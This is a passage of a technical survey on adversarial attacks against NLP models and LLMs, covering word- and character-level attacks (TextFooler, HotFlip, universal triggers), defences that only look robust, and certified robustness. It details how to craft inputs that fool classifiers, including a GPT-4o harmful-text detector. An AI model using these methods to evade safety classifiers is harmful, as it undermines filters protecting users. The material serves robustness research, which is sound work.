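| 50 | 13.7% (11.4%) | 90.7% (31.0%) | 90.7% (14.0%) |
| 100 | 51.9% (13.9%) | 93.6% (27.2%) | 93.6% (12.4%) |
| 150 | 73.2% (14.9%) | 94.6% (24.1%) | 94.6% (12.1%) |

The answer-only attacks succeeded far more often, even with less information. This is compatible with the claim that they need more queries, because the two kinds of attack use their queries differently. TextFooler uses about 20 queries to rank the words of a typical MR sentence before it tries a replacement. The answer-only attacks make many changes at once and often cause a wrong answer early, then use the remaining queries to make the text resemble the original. Their success rates are identical because they share a starting step in this comparison.

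Answer-only attacks can therefore find a change that works without extra queries, but they need more queries to find a small one. After 150 queries, Maheshwary and colleagues' attack still altered 24% of the words. Some of the early successes may also have changed the text's meaning. GPT-4o assigned the original label to only 66% of the MR sentences altered by LBA, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered sentences.

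The limit on how many words an attack can change matters as much as the limit on queries. In Guo and colleagues' test, LeapAttack, another answer-only method, succeeded on 93.6% of MR sentences with 100 queries and changed 17% of the words. In the PivotAttack paper, with the same dataset, kind of model and query limit, it succeeded on only 37.6% and changed 5% of the words. The second test probably had a much stricter limit on changes. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how much of the text the attack could change.

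The difference in query limits also affects the results on LLMs. LBA had 50 queries for each MR sentence and 200 for each Yelp review, while PivotAttack had 100 for each sentence or review. The table again shows the share of words changed in brackets.

| Model | Attack | Success on MR | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | LBA | 89.6% (14.9%) | 63.1% (12.9%) |
| Vicuna 7B | LBA | 96.6% (11.4%) | 74.7% (9.8%) |
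| GPT-4o mini | LBA | 71.7% (19.8%) | 50.7% (22.3%) |
| Gemma 3 | PivotAttack | 62.2% (4.8%) | 39.8% (0.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | PivotAttack | 44.1% (6.4%) | 16.1% (1.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on the task | PivotAttack | 32.1% (6.4%) | 3.9% (1.6%) |

Training Qwen2.5 on the task made it harder to attack. When the task was sorting Yahoo questions by topic, PivotAttack's success rate fell from 93.5% to 46.2%. The models in the table are all small or several generations old, so it shows what the attacks can do with a limited number of queries, but not how well the leading models of late 2026 would resist them.

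### Random and guided corruption

An attack involves choosing which words to change and searching for replacements that work. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, an IBM study by Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020), tested how much the choice of words matters by deleting or damaging either random words or the words most important to the model. The title uses "targeted" in the looser sense, for damage aimed at important words.

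To find the important words, Desai and colleagues used LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions. LIME removes different combinations of words from a text, queries the model with each version, and estimates how much each word contributed to the answer. They used 750 versions per text. They excluded very common words from both the random and the guided choices, and averaged the random results over three runs.

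They tested two older kinds of classifier. FastText is a simple, fast model based on words and short word sequences, and a Bi-LSTM is a neural network that processes a text in both directions. The datasets were SST2, IMDB, Yelp and DBPedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries to sort by category. The table shows accuracy after they deleted one or eight words.

| Model and dataset | Unaltered | One random word | One guided word | Eight random words | Eight guided words |
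|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, SST2 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 70.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, IMDB | 90.1 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| Bi-LSTM, Yelp | 96.6 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| Bi-LSTM, DBPedia | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| FastText, SST2 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 76.4 | 71.4 |
| FastText, IMDB | 87.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| FastText, Yelp | 93.1 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 89.8 |
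| FastText, DBPedia | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 89.2 | 90.1 |

For the Bi-LSTM, the choice of word mattered a great deal. Deleting one random word from each SST2 sentence cost it 4.8 points, while deleting one guided word cost it 12.5. On IMDB and Yelp, one guided deletion did slightly more damage than eight random ones. (On SST2 that comparison is less reliable, because the researchers skipped texts with too few words to delete and many of its sentences are short.)

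Guiding the deletions made little difference for FastText, except with eight deletions on SST2. On DBPedia, eight random deletions did more damage than eight guided ones. Desai and colleagues point out that long texts contain other words that can make up for a missing one, but the Bi-LSTM lost much more from guided deletions on the same long texts, so length doesn't explain the contrast between the models. FastText's predictions may depend on more words, or LIME may have ranked the words badly. When the researchers tuned LIME on a sample of Yelp reviews, deleting the word it ranked highest left FastText with 93.3% accuracy, slightly above its score on the full unaltered test set.

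They also added spelling errors or stray characters to the chosen words, or replaced them with synonyms, which produced 192 test sets. With eight altered words, accuracy on SST2 fell by up to 11.1% for FastText and 37.9% for the Bi-LSTM. Spelling errors and stray characters did much more harm than synonyms. The Bi-LSTM's accuracy on SST2 even rose by 4.8% as they replaced more words with synonyms, perhaps because some of the new words expressed the sentiment more clearly.

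The guided test by Desai and colleagues, which wasn't meant to fool the models, lies between a corruption test and an attack. Their program used the model to decide where to damage the text, but not how, and never checked whether a change had worked.

When TextFooler randomly chose which words to replace but still searched for the most harmful synonyms, BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 86.0% to 68.3%. When it ranked the words instead, accuracy fell to 11.5% with the same share of words changed. Each part of the search lowered accuracy on its own, but most of the drop came from combining them.

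Ranking words helps less when a search can keep trying others. On MR, against an older neural network, PivotAttack succeeded on 50.6% of sentences when it chose its key words carefully and 46.0% when it chose them at random. The sentences are short, so a search that starts with the wrong words can probably still reach the right ones before the budget runs out.

### What a failed search proves

A failed search shows only that the model withstood the altered texts the search tried. If each of the five less common words in the invented sentence had ten permitted replacements, the sentence would have 161,050 altered versions, of which TextFooler tried six. TextFooler also never returned to a word after choosing its replacement, so it would have missed the combination of "magnificent" and "stirring" even if no other pair had worked.

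A failed attack can be misleading when the query budget is small. With 50 queries, TextFooler failed on 86% of the MR sentences that BERT had originally classified correctly. With 150 queries, it failed on only 27%. Well over half of the sentences had therefore survived the 50-query attack only because it ran out of queries.

PivotAttack can stop even sooner. To save queries, it first hides random words in the text, and if the model's answer almost never changes, it abandons the text without trying any synonyms. This is sensible for an attacker with a limited number of queries, but a tester who counts those texts as robust is guessing that synonyms would have failed too.

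A filter can also make an attack fail. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5% with its check on sentence meaning and to 6.2% without it. The additional texts that fooled BERT don't pass the check, so they don't count as BERT's errors when the check is applied. But a tester can make the same model look more robust by tightening the filter.

A failed search is better evidence of robustness when a larger budget no longer raises the success rate, and when several different attacks have failed on the same text. Even then, the attacks may share a limitation, such as changing only one word at a time, and an attack that uses the model's gradients might find an edit they missed.

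## Attacks that use the model's internals

A black-box attack such as TextFooler has to query the model to find out how each change to a text affects the output. An attacker with a copy of the model can estimate the effects of thousands of changes from a single calculation. Outsiders can run these white-box attacks only on models whose parameters are public, but developers can run them on any of their own models.

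### Why gradients don't fit text

The calculation starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. For a classifier, it is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If p falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.80.

The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each number in the input changed slightly. To attack an image classifier, a program can make every pixel a little lighter or darker, whichever raises the loss. The result is still a picture and looks almost the same as the original.

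Changing the input by a small step along the gradient doesn't work with text. A model that reads characters receives each one as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the current character's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. A small step might produce 0.98 of an "a" and 0.02 of a "b", which isn't a character. Models that read words or tokens turn each one into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a point slightly away from the embedding of "good" usually doesn't belong to any word.

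### Estimating the effect of one new letter

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient only to rank whole-letter replacements. Replacing the letter a with b changes two entries of the one-hot vector. The entry for a goes from 1 to 0, and the entry for b goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying each change by its derivative and adding the results gives an estimate of the change in the loss J:

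J(new text) − J(old text) ≈ (+1) × ∂J/∂x_b + (−1) × ∂J/∂x_a = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Suppose the derivative is 0.2 for the current letter, and 0.9 and 0.5 for two candidates. The first candidate should raise the loss by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the second by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so HotFlip ranks the first higher. If the estimates were exact, the first would cut the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to about 0.45, and the second to about 0.67.

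Subtracting the current letter's derivative matters when the program compares different positions. A candidate letter might have a derivative of 1.0, but if the letter it would replace has a derivative of 0.6, the estimated gain is only 0.4.

A text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 96 has 9,500 possible single-character replacements. Testing each one would take 9,500 runs of the model. HotFlip ranks them all after one forward pass to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements, because every later letter in the word moves by one place.

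The estimate can be wrong because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and a new letter is a large one. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) found a rank correlation of 0.61 between estimated and true increases in the loss in translation experiments. This correlation is high enough to pick out promising edits, but an attacker still has to run the model on the altered text to see whether it fails.

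### Searching for several edits

A single-letter edit is often not enough, so a greedy search makes the edit with the highest estimate, recalculates the gradient on the new text, and repeats. It can miss a pair of edits that work well together. In the example above, suppose the best second edit adds only 0.2 after the first candidate (0.7), but 0.8 after the other candidate (0.3). The greedy search chooses the first candidate and ends with 0.9, although the other pair would total 1.1.

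A beam search keeps several partly edited texts at each step. With a beam width of two, it would keep both candidates, work out the best next edit for each, and find the better pair of edits. With a beam width of ten, making three edits takes at most 30 forward passes and 30 backward passes through the model. Testing every replacement at every step would take up to 285,000 passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level classifier that sorted AG News stories into four categories. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95% confidence). Using beam search with a beam width of ten and changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack produced wrong answers with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. Greedy search was less effective, especially at producing confident errors. The edits had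 little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy was 85.7% on altered stories and 87.5% on unaltered ones.

Training on HotFlip's edits lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, so most attacks still succeeded. Training on random letter changes lowered it only to 95.6%. The HotFlip edits used for training came from a faster, weaker version of the attack, which chose all its letter changes after one backward pass.

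HotFlip was much less effective on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on sentences from film reviews, allowing a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and excluding very common words. With one or two swaps, they could change the model's classification of only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Ranking replacements by gradient doesn't help if the rules permit very few of them.

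### One phrase for many inputs

HotFlip needs a new search for every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead looked for universal triggers, short phrases that push a model towards a chosen wrong answer when added to almost any input. To make a classifier call positive reviews negative, their program works as follows:

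1. Put "the the the" in front of each review in a batch of positive reviews.
2. Calculate the loss for the label "negative" and average its gradient over the batch.
3. Use a version of HotFlip's estimate to list the words that should lower this loss most at each position in the phrase.
4. Test the listed words on the batch, keep the best combinations with a beam search, and repeat with another batch.

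The search lowers the loss because it now measures how far the model is from the answer the attacker wants. Wallace and colleagues banned words that express sentiment, so the search couldn't simply add "terrible". It produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

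Natural language inference models were even easier to mislead. Putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis reduced accuracy on SNLI items labelled "implied" from about 90% to 0.5% or less on three models, including one not used in the search for triggers. One model labelled 99.4% of these items as contradictions, which fits the annotation artefact in which negative words are associated with contradictions. On items whose correct label was contradiction, the best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. The near-zero scores may overstate the models' faults, because adding "nobody" can change the hypothesis's meaning.

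For question answering, Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question and searched for words to put around it. An attack succeeded only if the model returned exactly that answer. On SQuAD, the triggers succeeded on nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions against the model used in the search. The "who" trigger succeeded on 48.3% of questions for that model and between 4.2% and 21.9% for three others. The attack resembles Jia and Liang's added sentences, but adds the same words to every passage instead of a new distractor for each question.

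These results are from models that predate today's LLMs. The phrases are also conspicuous, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can catch ungrammatical strings like "zoning tapping fiennes". However, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a method for generating triggers that look natural to people.

### Searching over probabilities

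Gradient-based attacks can also search over mixtures of words and turn them into real text at the end. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives each position in a text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One position might have 0.7 for "good", 0.2 for "decent" and 0.1 for "fine". The model receives the average of the three embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. A small change in the probabilities makes a small change in the loss, so ordinary gradient methods work.

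A model could respond to such a blend in ways it never would to a real word. To reduce this risk, the attack uses the Gumbel-softmax formula to add random noise to the scores behind the probabilities before each run. When one of the formula's parameters is set low, each noisy blend is close to a single token, but the calculation still has a gradient. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the attack draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities and stops at the first one the model gets wrong.

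The loss also includes two penalties meant to keep the text fluent and close to the original. One is for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other is for a drop in similarity to the original, as measured by another model. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack on 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | BERT | GPT-2 | XLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1 → 2.5 | 94.8 → 6.6 | 94.4 → 5.4 |
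| Yelp | 97.3 → 4.7 | 97.8 → 2.9 | 96.3 → 3.4 |
| IMDB | 93.0 → 3.0 | 93.8 → 7.6 | 87.6 → 0.1 |
| DBPedia | 99.2 → 7.1 | 99.2 → 5.2 | 99.1 → 7.6 |

A penalty makes changes in meaning less likely but doesn't prevent them. In one inference item about pesticide in water, the attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". The model's prediction then changed from "contradiction" to "implied", which may well be the right answer for the new sentence. Some of the failures in the table could be of this kind.

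Another problem is that the tokens an attack chooses can change when the finished text is tokenised again. The attack might choose "jui" and "cy" to form "juicy", but the tokeniser may split that word into "juic" and "y", which the search never tested. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail. They calculated all their results after re-tokenising the finished text.

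The method took about 20 seconds per text. It can replace tokens but not add or remove them, and it needs a very large table of probabilities. For a 200-token review and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the table has six million entries, even though most successful attacks change only a few tokens.

### When a model only looks robust

A white-box attack can fail because the gradient is uninformative, even if the model makes many errors on the allowed inputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference and found that seven relied on uninformative gradients. Attacks designed for each of these seven fully defeated six and partly defeated the other.

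They identified three ways in which defences spoil gradients, and all of them could occur in a text system:

- A step has no useful derivative. A spelling corrector in front of a classifier, for instance, either changes a word completely or leaves it alone. An attacker can run the real corrector forwards and treat it as if it changed nothing when calculating the gradient.
- The system makes random changes to the input, so each run gives a different gradient. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs.
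- The calculation is so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. An attacker can rewrite the problem to avoid the long calculation.

A tester should suspect misleading gradients if a white-box attack does worse than a black-box attack, since it has all the information the black-box attack has. Other warning signs are random guessing that finds errors a gradient search misses, and an attack that fails even with no limit on its changes. But a defence can pass these checks and still have misleading gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the checks as conclusive in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

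A text classifier can look robust only because it is overconfident. Classifiers usually calculate a raw score for each label and convert the scores to probabilities. Suppose the scores are 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", which gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. If deleting a word lowers the first score to 1, the probability drops to 0.73, and the attacker can see that the word matters. If the developer multiplies all scores by ten, the two probabilities become 0.999999998 and 0.99995. The model still gives every text the same label, but the attacker sees almost no change in probability when the word is deleted.

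Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on sentences from film reviews. They then rescaled the model's scores to give sensible probabilities, ran the attacks on this recalibrated copy, and tested the original model on the altered texts. The table shows accuracy under attack. DeepWordBug is an attack that changes letters.

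| Model | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 17.8 | 20.1 |
| Same model, made overconfident | 54.4 | 65.6 |
| Same overconfident model, attack on recalibrated copy | 17.8 | 21.6 |
| Model with a robustness training method (DDi-AT) | 56.5 | 66.7 |
| DDi-AT model, attack on recalibrated copy | 18.4 | 22.9 |

The overconfident model was no more robust than the ordinary one, since the two always give the same label. The DDi-AT result is more worrying because one step of the training method made the model extremely confident by accident. The model's apparent threefold gain almost vanished after recalibration. TextFooler doesn't use gradients, so the problem also affects black-box attacks that depend on the model's probabilities.

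Evaluators therefore need to adapt the attack to the defence by attacking the whole system, including any spelling corrector or random step, and checking whether the signals that guide the search are informative. Raina and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model in every robustness test. Even after recalibration, a different training method raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% in their tests.

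### Proofs of robustness

An attack gives only an upper bound on adversarial robustness and a proof gives a lower bound, so using both shows the range that contains the true value.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports both bounds for classifiers of IMDB reviews. An attacker may replace every word with one of up to eight similar words, as long as the result isn't too improbable. The median review has 10³¹ allowed versions.

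Their proofs use interval bound propagation, which tracks a range for each number in the model instead of a single value. Suppose a review consists of the single word "good", which the attacker may change to "fine" or "decent". Each word has an embedding of two numbers, and the model computes its score as 3 × the first number − 2 × the second.

| Word | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
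| good | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| decent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Range | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.3 |

The lowest possible score in the bottom row is 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1. If scores above zero count as positive, the proof succeeds, and no allowed replacement can change the label. If the threshold is 0.3, the proof fails even though all three words score above 0.3. The bound of 0.1 combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "decent", and none of the three words has both. A larger model passes the ranges through many layers, and each layer can add more of these impossible combinations.

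Jia and colleagues tightened the ranges by training models to keep the worst possible loss within them low. They compared this with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered copies of each training review. The attack is a genetic algorithm that searches for harmful combinations of words. They tested the same type of network on 1,000 test reviews.

| Training | Proved correct (lower bound) | Correct under attack (upper bound) |
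|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Data augmentation | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Training on the bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The true robustness on these reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0% for the model trained on the bounds, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the one trained with data augmentation. The 0.3% lower bound doesn't show that the second model fails on nearly every review, because the ranges used in the proofs may be too wide to prove that it is robust. The proofs took 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the attack took more than three hours.

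The training that gave this guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. The guarantee covers only the listed word replacements, not typos, added words or paraphrases.

A simpler defence would give all similar words the same code, as Jones and colleagues later did with typos. Jia and colleagues found that similarity links too many words for this to work. When they linked each word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, including both "good" and "bad".

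### Proof by voting

Interval bounds didn't extend well to deeper models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the model as a black box. It makes many random versions of a text, runs the model on each, and returns the most common label.

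*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes the random versions by replacing each word with one from a list of up to 100 related words, and similar words have similar lists. If the lists for "good" and "fine" share 95 of their 100 words, most random versions of a review containing "good" could also come from the same review with "fine" instead. The vote therefore can't differ much between the two reviews, however the model behaves.

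Ye and colleagues turn this into a bound. For each word, q is the smallest share of its list that it has in common with the list of any allowed synonym. The most that any label's share of the vote can change is Q, which is 1 minus the product of the q values of all the words the attacker may change. The leading label is safe if it is ahead by more than 2Q, because it could lose Q while the runner-up gains Q.

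Suppose an attacker can change three words with q values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. Their product is 0.81, so Q is 0.19 and the top label must lead by 38 points. A vote of 90% to 10% is safe, but 65% to 35% isn't. The program estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

With BERT on IMDB, the method provably classified 87.4% of reviews correctly under any combination of listed synonyms. An ordinary BERT model had 91% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. The 87.4% guarantee covers only the voting system, not BERT alone, and only attacks that use the same synonyms.

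Longer word lists make the vote more stable but also make the random versions less like the original. With a simpler network, the share of reviews proved correct was 65.6% with lists of 20 words, 81.2% with 100 and 65.1% with 1,000. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was about 88% with the two shorter lists and 67.5% with the longest.

### What limits proofs for large models

Methods that track ranges of values through a model are still limited to very small models, far from the scale of an LLM. The largest transformer in the scaling tests of *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had 265,000 parameters, while the standard version of BERT, from 2018, has about 110 million. Each proof for that transformer took about 54 seconds. The proofs are improving, as the method's ranges were about a fifth as wide as those from interval bounds.

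Voting works with a model of any size, including one available only through an API, but its guarantees for LLMs cover changes to only a few words. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to GPT-3.5. On average, its guarantees covered changes to 1.58 words in sentences from film reviews, 3.51 words in news stories and 1.16 words in school maths problems. Each guarantee required 1,000 altered versions of the input.

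A common form of voting, which hides random words, illustrates why these numbers are so low. Suppose 16 of the 20 words in a sentence are hidden each time the model runs. If an attacker changes one word, it is visible in 20% of the runs, so up to 20% of the votes could switch. With two changed words, at least one is visible in 37% of the runs, and with three, in 51%. Three changes could therefore in principle overturn even a unanimous vote, so the method can't prove that any prediction would survive them. Hiding more words would help, but it would leave the model only a few to work with.

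Wang and colleagues fill the gaps with synonyms so that the model still gets readable text. This weakens the guarantee, because their proof assumes that the original and altered sentences get the same words in the gaps, and a hidden word that the attacker has changed may have different synonyms. Their method also removes less important words before it starts, and the guarantee counts only changes to the remaining words.

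Other recent figures are similar. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used random token changes with a GPT-4o classifier that detects harmful text, and guaranteed the classifier's answer against about two token changes on average. They also found that randomness can make attacks fail without making a system robust, so the upper bound on robustness from an attack may be far too high for systems that use voting.

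Most of these proofs also need a short list of possible answers. A voting system can count votes for "positive" and "negative", but two correct translations of a sentence may share few words, so there is no obvious way to count votes for a translation. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could give useful guarantees for translation.

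## White-box and black-box, targeted and untargeted attacks compared

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model and in which errors count as success. The table gives an example of each combination.

| What the attacker uses | Any error counts | Only a chosen error counts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters or gradients (white-box) | HotFlip changes "mood" to "mooP" in a news story, and any wrong category is a success | A misspelling of the German "Psychotherapeut" makes a translation system write "psychopath" instead of "therapist" |
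| Only the model's outputs (black-box) | TextFooler swaps words in an inference item until the model gives either of the two wrong labels | A genetic search replaces "runner" with "racer" to make a model find a contradiction between two sentences |

The "racer" example comes from a survey of attacks, *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The model was 86% confident that the original sentence followed from the premise. After the swap, it answered "contradiction" with 43% confidence.

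Both distinctions are cruder than the table suggests. A black-box attacker may see probabilities, only final answers, or nothing at all until the edits are finished. An attacker's goal may also fall between targeted and untargeted. For example, an attacker may want one word to disappear from a translation. Most errors would not achieve this, but many different outputs would. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that rate texts, such as those that rank search results. An attacker of these models wants a text to get a higher score than it deserves, which doesn't fit well in either the targeted or the untargeted column.

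### One translation study, three goals

In 2017 Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite this case in their 2018 translation study and point out that translating the phrase as "fish bicycle" would have been much less serious. They therefore tested attacks with three goals: causing any error, removing a particular word from the translation, and replacing that word with another chosen word.

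They trained systems to translate TED talks into English from French, German and Czech, and tested each on about 1,100 sentences. The systems processed the source text as characters. An attack could replace, insert or delete a character, or swap two neighbouring ones, but only if the result was a word the system didn't know. For example, changing "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked) was not allowed, because "naked" would then be a reasonable translation.

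The white-box attack chose its edits with HotFlip's gradient estimate. The black-box attack made random edits.

**Causing any error.** In the first test, both attacks made one edit in every word. The table shows BLEU scores, with lower scores meaning more damage. The systems scored between 26 and 38 on unaltered text.

| Edit | French, guided | French, random | German, guided | German, random | Czech, guided | Czech, random |
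|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.50 | 6.87 | 4.31 | 6.09 |
| Insert | 4.74 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 5.86 |
| Delete | 4.99 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.73 | 6.30 | 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.74 | 6.05 | 5.82 |

Random edits did nearly as much damage as gradient-guided ones, and random swaps did slightly more in German and Czech. The gradient helped most with replacements, where the attacker has to choose a new letter as well as a position.

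With an error in every word, the translations were already close to worthless, so a better attack could hardly make them worse. The guided attack also chose each word's edit separately, using an estimate of the loss rather than BLEU. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that when a system is this fragile, the ability to cause any error is a poor basis for comparing attacks.

Their training experiments support this. They retrained the systems on text with random or guided edits, then tested them on both kinds of edits. These are the French results.

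| Training | Unaltered text | Random edits | Guided edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| With random edits | 34.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| With guided edits | 37.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |

If the researchers had tested only random edits, the second and third systems would have looked equally robust. But guided edits did great damage to the second. According to the paper, the researchers added the guided edits for this system to text that already contained random ones, so the random edits caused some of that damage.

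The second goal was to remove a word from the translation, so the white-box attack raised the loss on that word only. It used a greedy search and could change up to 20% of the characters. In one German sentence, changing "verdammt" to "öberdammt" removed "damn" from the English. An attacker could use the same method to remove a "not".

An attack that turns the whole translation into gibberish also removes the word, so the researchers set a stricter test:

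BLEU(original translation, attacked translation) / BLEU(original translation, perfect result) ≥ α

The perfect result is the original translation with only the one word blanked out. Suppose it scores 80 against the original, and the attacked translation scores 60. The ratio is 0.75, so the attack succeeds if α is 0.7 but fails if α is 0.8. In the "damn" example the ratio was 0.52, because other parts of the sentence changed too. As printed, the formula would also accept an unchanged translation, so it presumably applies only once the word has been removed.

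The white-box attack was significantly more successful than random edits in all three languages. Ebrahimi and colleagues plot the success rates as curves without giving exact numbers, but they list the effort involved.

| | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters changed, guided | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Characters changed, random | 7.7 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Queries, guided | 2,300 | 1,900 | 1,200 |
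| Queries, random | 8,900 | 7,800 | 6,100 |

The query figures appear to be totals for each test set. For French, that would be about two queries per sentence with the gradient and eight without. Despite this difference, the two attacks took about the same time to run, because calculating gradients and sorting the candidates is slow. The character counts include only attempts that removed the word, so they leave out sentences where an attack used up its allowance and failed.

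**Inserting a chosen word.** The third goal was to replace a word in the translation with a specific other one. The English vocabularies had between 49,000 and 69,000 words, most of which would be almost impossible to force into a given sentence. The researchers therefore chose the system's second most likely word at that point, and used a beam search that kept five candidates. Changing "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin" turned "feminist" into "ruin" and left the rest intact.

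Success rates were much lower than for removing a word, but the white-box attack again did significantly better. The graphs' scales end at roughly 35% for French, 40% for German and 50% for Czech, so even the white-box attack probably failed on at least half of the sentences. When the goal was the hundredth most likely word, attacks succeeded less than a tenth as often. One successful attack turned "competition" into "throwaway", but only by changing "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no reader would recognise.

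### Why a harder goal rewards knowledge

Random search works well when many edits would succeed. Suppose half of the possible edits to a sentence cause some error, but only one in 5,000 makes the model output the word the attacker wants. An attacker who tries edits at random then needs two tries on average to cause any error and 5,000 to get the chosen word.

A white-box attacker can use the gradient to rank all the edits at once, for either an untargeted or a targeted attack, by changing the loss. If the ranking puts the right edit in the top 20, the attacker needs at most 20 tries. Knowing the gradient can save thousands of tries in a targeted attack, but it saves almost none in an untargeted one.

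This also explains the results for the retrained French systems. Once a model has learned to cope with most edits, it rarely makes errors of any kind, so even an untargeted attacker, who would accept any error, must search hard to find one.

Targeted attacks also tend to be harder when a model has more possible outputs. An attacker can often push a text towards a particular category when there are only a dozen, but a translation system has tens of thousands of possible words at each position.

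An attacker who sees the model's probabilities but not its gradients can keep any edit that raises the probability of the answer they want. As *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) points out, this takes more queries than a white-box attack. It is still far more efficient than random edits. The translation study therefore measures how much gradients improve on random edits, which is probably much more than they improve on a well-designed black-box search.

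### Black-box attacks that see the scores

White-box access made little difference in an earlier study where the black-box attacker could see the model's confidence. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) attacked one classifier that sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories and another that sorted reviews and opinions.

Both versions of their attack identified phrases typical of each category, to decide what to insert, and the phrases that matter most in a particular text, to decide where to edit. The white-box version calculated gradients for all the training texts and collected the words with the largest gradients. The black-box version replaced each word in turn with blank spaces and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. In an entry about a British television series, blanking out "television" lowered the model's confidence in the category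 "film" from 95.5% to 53.3%.

People then wrote the edits, which took about 15 minutes per text. Adding the word "historic" to a description of Uganda's stock exchange changed the model's label from "company" to "building", with 88.6% confidence. The model classified a description of a light aircraft as a film after the attackers added a made-up sentence about it appearing in a romantic movie. These were targeted attacks, and the researchers moved one entry about transport into each of the 13 other categories.

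About 80% of the typical phrases that Liang and colleagues found were the same with and without gradients. Each method also found useful words that the other missed. The gradient method found "disappointed" and "terrible" in product reviews, while the method without gradients, which blanks out words, found "beautiful" and "charming" in film reviews. They concluded that the two methods complement each other. For the encyclopaedia, finding the phrases took 116 hours with gradients and 107 hours without.

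The paper compares lists of phrases, though, and doesn't report separate success rates for white-box and black-box access. A person who writes each edit by hand can also make up for a phrase missing from a list. The black-box attacker had the classifier's training texts and confidence scores, much more than most outsiders have. The study does show that an attacker with that much information can make the classifier assign a chosen wrong category, out of 14, without using gradients.

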